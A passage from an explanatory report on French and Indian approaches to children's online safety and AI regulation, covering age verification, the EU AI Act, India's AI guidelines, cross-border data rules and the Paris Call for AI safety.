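4. The network checks the signature and opens the account. It doesn't learn the teenager's name or date of birth.
5. The app never uses that proof again, so two websites can't compare proofs to work out that they have the same user.

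The organisation that issued the proof plays no part in the last three steps, so it doesn't find out which network the teenager joined. It could still identify the teenager if it kept copies of the proofs and the network shared the one it received. A technique called a zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone show mathematically that it holds a valid proof without handing the proof over.

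An Aadhaar-based check could reach far more people, since almost every Indian has an Aadhaar number, but its privacy depends on the method. If a social network checks a date of birth online through UIDAI, the body that runs Aadhaar, UIDAI can see which organisation asked. A signed credential stored on the user's phone avoids this and works much like the European app. Aadhaar's dates of birth are also not always reliable, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that an Aadhaar card is not proof of age.

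Both systems confirm that someone is old enough, but not that the same person is holding the phone afterwards. This matters more in India, where many children use a parent's phone. Teenagers can also use a VPN to appear to be in a country without age checks.

Many platforms estimate age from a selfie instead of checking documents. This is convenient, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a year or two, which is a serious problem when the software has to tell a 14-year-old from a 15-year-old. In 2025 some British users got past a face check using a video game character.

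Checks that require documents carry a different risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held partly to handle disputes about age. TRIS's *Contribution relative à la notification 2026/0185/FR (France)* (2026), a submission on the French bill in the EU's database of draft technical rules, warned of this kind of mass data collection by private companies. Its main complaint was that Europe had no robust, widely available public alternative. The European app is meant to be one, but it will protect privacy only if platforms accept it and people use it.

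### Do age bans work?

Australia is the best place to look. Its restrictions for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. The law puts the duty on platforms, which face large fines for breaking it, and doesn't punish children or parents. By mid-January, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or no longer in use.

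The number shows that companies can find many underage accounts when the law forces them to look, but not how many children came back. Teenagers have got round the restrictions with VPNs, false birthdates and their parents' accounts, according to Vision IAS's *Regulating social media* (2026). Account numbers also can't show whether children sleep better or feel less anxious, which is the policy's aim.

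The evidence on harm is disputed. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Some children do suffer serious harm, for example from bullying or sexual extortion, but this is a better argument for dealing with those dangers than for keeping every child off social media.

Children's rights advocates make a similar point. According to UN News (2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, blames addictive features such as autoplay and constant notifications, and warns that bans may push children towards less monitored sites. An expert interviewed in *France's social media ban on under-15s 'likely ineffective'* (Jones, 2026) wants stronger EU rules on platform design and data use.

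A social media ban could also widen existing inequalities in India. The Indian Express' *Social media ban for children may be intrusive and hard to enforce* argues that gender norms already limit girls' access to phones and can make parental consent harder to get. It adds that LGBTQIA+ children may lose a place to express themselves, and that some Indian parents help their children lie about their age. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wants a public consultation before any age limit, according to CADE's *Internet Freedom Foundation publishes factsheet on children's use of social media*. One father in Bhopal told DW that he didn't know which was worse, letting children stay online or "forcing them into digital isolation".

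Governments that favour bans have answered some of these objections. Macron argued in Delhi that children shouldn't see online what the law forbids offline. Albanese has compared the Australian law to age limits on alcohol, which some teenagers also evade but few people want to abolish. That comparison is a fair reply to the complaint about evasion but a weaker one to the complaint about girls' access, because children don't need alcohol to find information or talk to friends.

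### What France and India did agree on

India and France's only substantial agreement on protecting children online is in the Innovation Roadmap 2030. Its child safety clause, published on PMIndia, lists three areas for joint work.

One is "privacy-preserving age assurance", which covers both age verification and age estimation. Another is safety by design, which means building protections into a product from the start, such as switching off autoplay by default for young users of a social network. The third is "outcome-based safety standards" for AI systems that "materially interact with children". Such a standard sets a required result and lets the company decide how to reach it. For example, regulators might require that a chatbot never encourage self-harm in a set of test conversations.

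The clause builds on an expert group on AI and child safety that met at the AI Impact Summit, and on India's "emerging techno-legal framework" for protecting children online. The governments don't describe the group's findings or the framework's contents, and they set no minimum age.

Macron had wanted to use France's G7 presidency for the same cause. India attended the June summit in Evian as a guest, not a member, so the meeting could not commit it to a ban.

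The roadmap's focus on AI fills a gap, because a social media ban doesn't necessarily cover chatbots. The French law applied to platforms where users communicate with one another and discover other people's content. Talking to a chatbot involves neither, so a child under 15 who was barred from Instagram could still have used an AI companion. India's consent rule is broader in this respect because it covers any company that processes a child's personal data, including a chatbot developer.

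## Can Indian and European AI rules be made compatible?

France cannot settle AI rules with India by itself, because most of the AI rules that apply in France are EU law. The main one, the EU AI Act, applies directly in every member state. France cannot exempt an Indian product from it or treat an Indian approval as a European one. For India and Europe to accept each other's product tests, India would have to negotiate with the EU as a whole.

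France can still fund joint research, send its regulators to meet their Indian counterparts and argue in Brussels for changes to the rules. The AI Act doesn't cover military and national security uses, so the two governments could agree on rules for military AI without the European Commission.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which Macron defended in Delhi, came into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four classes, which the white paper by the France India AI Initiative summarises:

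- Unacceptable risk: the act bans these practices outright. They include harmful manipulation and software that infers people's political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.
- High risk: this class covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and policing.
- Limited risk: companies have to be open about the AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or by labelling a deepfake.
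- Minimal risk: spam filters and AI in video games have no binding duties.

The developer of a high-risk system has most of the obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write detailed documentation, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the rules.

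General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their developers must document each model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their models openly can skip some of the documentation. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Foreign developers have the same duties, so Sarvam would have to meet the basic ones to offer its models in France.

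The EU's amendment to the act came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postpones those duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table combines the original act's dates with the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

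| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including machine-readable marks on the output of new generative AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market |
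| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

### India's guidelines and the laws behind them

India has no equivalent of the AI Act. In November 2025 its IT ministry published AI governance guidelines with seven principles, including accountability, "people first" and "innovation over restraint". The guidelines create no legal duties. They rest on the view that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime can deal with most harms from AI, and that each sector's regulators should apply them.

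The government has begun to look for gaps in those laws. For example, it is considering whether the Information Technology Act of 2000 should define the responsibilities of AI developers and of the organisations that use their systems. It also wants to know whether limits on reusing personal data for new purposes suit modern AI.

The guidelines would leave the rest to voluntary measures. For low-risk uses, they suggest basic commitments such as transparency reports and a way for people to complain. Uses in health or finance may need stronger commitments. Companies that adopt safeguards could get public certification or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they test new products under a regulator's supervision.

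So India, like the EU, asks for more care where the risks are greater. The main difference is enforcement. Most breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In India, a company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

Since 20 February 2026, the day after Macron's speech, online platforms in India have had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. They also have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government. The labelling rule is similar to the EU's marking duty, and a developer could probably use the same hidden marker to meet both. This is the best example so far of compatible binding rules, although the partnership played no part in it.

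### An X-ray tool from Bengaluru to Lyon

Suppose a company in Bengaluru makes software that flags possible tuberculosis or lung cancer on chest X-rays. It wants to sell the software to hospitals in India and in Lyon.

In India, software for diagnosing disease counts as a medical device. The company needs a licence under the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, and must show that its quality system is sound and that the software is safe and works as claimed. India's AI guidelines add no compulsory requirements.

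To sell in Lyon, the company has to go through a separate European process:

1. It appoints a representative in the EU, whom the authorities there can contact and hold responsible.
2. It prepares a technical file, with clinical evidence that the software works for the patients it is meant for.
3. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for this work, audits the company and checks the file.
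4. The company adds the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules, and can then sell the software anywhere in the EU.
5. The hospital trains its staff to use the software and watches for errors. Under French law, doctors also have to make sure that the patient knows about the AI.

From August 2028 the AI Act will add its high-risk duties to this process. Nearly all diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk because a notified body must already assess it, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Industry groups wanted device law alone to cover medical AI, and the European Parliament proposed something similar, but the final compromise kept both laws. The Commission can exempt devices from AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. It has also proposed a revision that would make device law the main framework, so the rules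 could change again before 2028.

If the company sells one copy in the EU before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that version without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to launch early, but also a reason not to improve an old model. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

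Much of the evidence could serve in both places, even though the approvals are separate:

| Evidence | Useful in both India and the EU? |
|---|---|
| Quality system based on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers | Yes, but each side checks it separately |
| Software and cybersecurity tests that follow international standards | Mostly |
| Accuracy on Indian X-rays | Partly; the company also needs evidence for European patients |
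| Risk file, logs and instructions for human oversight | Yes; the AI Act will require them, and in India they can show voluntary safeguards |
| The approval itself | No |

Tuberculosis is far more common in India than in France, so a model trained on Indian X-rays might diagnose it too often in French patients. The AI Act requires developers to use data suited to the place where the system will be used.

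India already gives some weight to European approval. Its medical device rules generally let a company import a device already sold in the EU without running a new clinical trial in India. The EU offers Indian companies nothing similar, so it is easier to bring a French X-ray tool to India than an Indian one to France.

### What does "interoperable" promise?

Two countries can make their rules compatible to very different degrees:

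- With identical rules, the same law applies in both places and one check is enough. EU countries do this among themselves.
- With mutual recognition, the laws can differ, but each side accepts the other's tests or certificates.
- With shared technical standards, each side makes its own decision but asks for the same evidence, measured in the same way.
- With dialogue alone, officials explain their rules to each other, and companies may notice no difference.

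The governance clause of the Innovation Roadmap 2030, published by PMIndia, commits the two governments only to "encourage cooperation" on "interoperable, risk-based approaches". This requires little more than dialogue, although the clause's reference to standards bodies suggests that the aim is shared standards.

The clause doesn't support mutual recognition. In the same roadmap, the governments explicitly promise to recognise each other's university degrees, but they include nothing comparable on AI tests or certificates. France and India signed an agreement on degrees in 2018 and now intend to extend it.

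The promise not to stifle innovation or "national development" also weakens the clause. Either government could cite it against almost any binding duty. It probably matters more to India, which wants AI to spread quickly through public services, but France also worries that regulation could hold back companies such as Mistral.

Shared standards are the most realistic goal. Both countries take part in international work on AI standards, and neither needs a new law to do more of it. The European standards for high-risk AI are late, so Indian experts may still be able to influence the international standards that European drafters use.

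Mutual recognition may be possible in the long run. Under the AI Act, a testing organisation outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. India and the EU showed that they can reach difficult deals when they finished negotiating a free trade agreement in January 2026. The AI Working Group could prepare proposals for a recognition agreement, but France and India couldn't conclude one between themselves.

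### The white paper's proposals

The most detailed proposals come from the regulation chapter of the France India AI Initiative's white paper. Ahmed Baladi and Laurie-Anne Ancenys, technology lawyers at large international firms in Paris, led the work with Chinmay Tumbe of the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. The two lawyers advise companies on rules like these and know the practical difficulties well. The chapter focuses more on the costs of the AI Act than on the harm it might prevent.

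The white paper's main complaint is that the act is long, rigid and expensive. It counts 579 sub-points in the act, against 316 in the EU's data protection law. The Commission estimated that a well-organised company would pay at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system, plus up to €7,500 to prove that it complies. Companies expect to pay much more. The white paper also criticises an early draft of the 2026 amendment, which made the start of the high-risk duties depend on a later decision by the Commission. The EU has since set fixed dates instead.

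These are the chapter's main recommendations:

- a joint regulatory sandbox for testing new AI products;
- oversight by the regulators of each sector, as in Britain, with less emphasis on a system's intended use;
- a "global grammar for trustworthy AI", meaning a shared set of voluntary principles;
- secure and lawful exchange of data between the two countries.

A separate chapter on cars proposes mutual recognition of AI safety certificates.

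The white paper is inconsistent about how closely the two systems should align. Its summary says the aim is not regulatory convergence, but its first recommendation calls for an alliance to drive "normative convergence". In their later article, Ancenys and Baladi explain that they want compatible principles, not uniform laws. But France and India already agree on most of the principles, such as fairness, safety and human oversight, and the company in Bengaluru still needs to know which of its tests a notified body will accept.

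The proposal to drop intended use as a criterion is also doubtful. Intended use can be a poor guide for a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything, but the maker of an X-ray tool can use it to determine exactly which rules apply. Medical device law relies on it as well. Only the EU could make this change.

The joint sandbox is the best of these ideas. Ancenys and Baladi compare it to a flight simulator, where a mistake does no harm. Under the AI Act, a company that completes a sandbox gets a report that can speed up its later assessment. If Indian regulators also considered that report, one trial would help the company in both markets, and each country would still decide for itself. India's guidelines also recommend sandboxes, but the roadmap doesn't mention them.

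### Can personal data flow freely?

Personal data can move fairly easily from India to France, but not from France to India.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, while the main duties in India's law start only in May 2027. Both laws require companies to have a lawful reason for using personal data and to keep it secure. They also give people a right to see their data and have it corrected or deleted.

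Several differences matter for AI. The Indian law relies mainly on consent, with a short list of exceptions, while the GDPR also lets a company use data for its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the person. Unlike the GDPR, the Indian law doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer can train a model on their public posts without asking. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection and limits important decisions made entirely by software, and the Indian law does neither.

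Indian law allows personal data to go abroad unless the government has restricted the destination, whereas the GDPR lets data leave the EU freely only if the Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. India was not on the Commission's list of approved destinations at the start of 2026, and these assessments usually take years.

Without such a decision, a French hospital can still send data under a standard contract, but it must first assess whether Indian authorities could access the data. This assessment is difficult because the Indian government can exempt its own agencies from the data protection law for reasons such as national security. The law also frees Indian companies from most duties when they process foreigners' data for a foreign client. This helps India's large outsourcing industry, but a patient in Lyon would rely mostly on the contract for protection.

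France also requires companies that host health data for French hospitals to hold a special certificate and store the data in the European Economic Area. The X-ray company would therefore do best to run its software on a server in Europe and give its engineers in Bengaluru as little access to patient data as possible.

The roadmap leaves all this unchanged. The two governments promise to work on data sharing "in compliance with national legal frameworks".

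### What Modi and Macron asked for in Evian

The G7 session on AI in Evian in June was a working lunch with the heads of technology companies. India attended as a partner country, along with Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, according to the University of Toronto's *Participants* (2026).

Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he also asked the United States to share its best systems. So, like Modi, Macron wanted access to American models, although he talked more about building alternatives. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" where countries could agree on limits, and said technology companies shouldn't be left to handle AI safety alone.

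Modi also asked for common standards, testing frameworks and sandboxes, according to his remarks published by PMINDIA. He wanted developers to build safety into AI from the start, and he called for tools such as digital watermarks to help people recognise deepfakes. He pointed to civil aviation and shipping, where countries have agreed on global rules, as models for cooperation.

Modi's comparison with aviation goes much further than India's own guidelines. International flights depend on binding minimum standards, and governments accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots. He may only have wanted a familiar example of countries working together, but if India followed the aviation model for AI, it would need the kind of law it has so far avoided.

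### The Paris Call and the most advanced models

France has been selective about which international appeals it joins. It did not sign a 21 September call by leaders from more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France published its own appeal.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of talks on 9 November with about 50 participants, some online. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks that would include shared technical standards and testing methods. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said that participants supported independent public assessments, faster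 alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

The ten companies that signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

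Six countries signed the declaration, including France and Canada, whose Prime Minister published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Netherlands was presumably another signatory, since its government published the text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

India probably didn't sign either, though the evidence is indirect. The official summary of the India–France dialogue in Paris the next day doesn't mention AI, and both governments would have had strong reasons to publicize an Indian signature.

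If India did stay out, its reasons are unknown. The content probably wasn't the main obstacle, since Modi had asked for common testing frameworks in June. India may have disliked a few governments and companies setting the terms for everyone else. It may also have seen little benefit in a text aimed mainly at developers of models that Indian companies don't yet make. It is also possible that Macron didn't ask India to join.

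The two countries also regulate the most advanced models differently. In France, the AI Act imposes binding duties on the developers of these models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. India relies on its AI Safety Institute for research and testing, and otherwise on voluntary commitments. India's approach is understandable because the country mostly uses such models rather than building them, and strict rules might lead foreign companies to delay launches there. But it leaves Indian banks and hospitals dependent on safety tests by other governments and the developers themselves.

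France could help by sharing test results with India, as far as confidentiality rules allow. The roadmap's governance clause covers "frontier and generative models", so the two governments could start without a new agreement.
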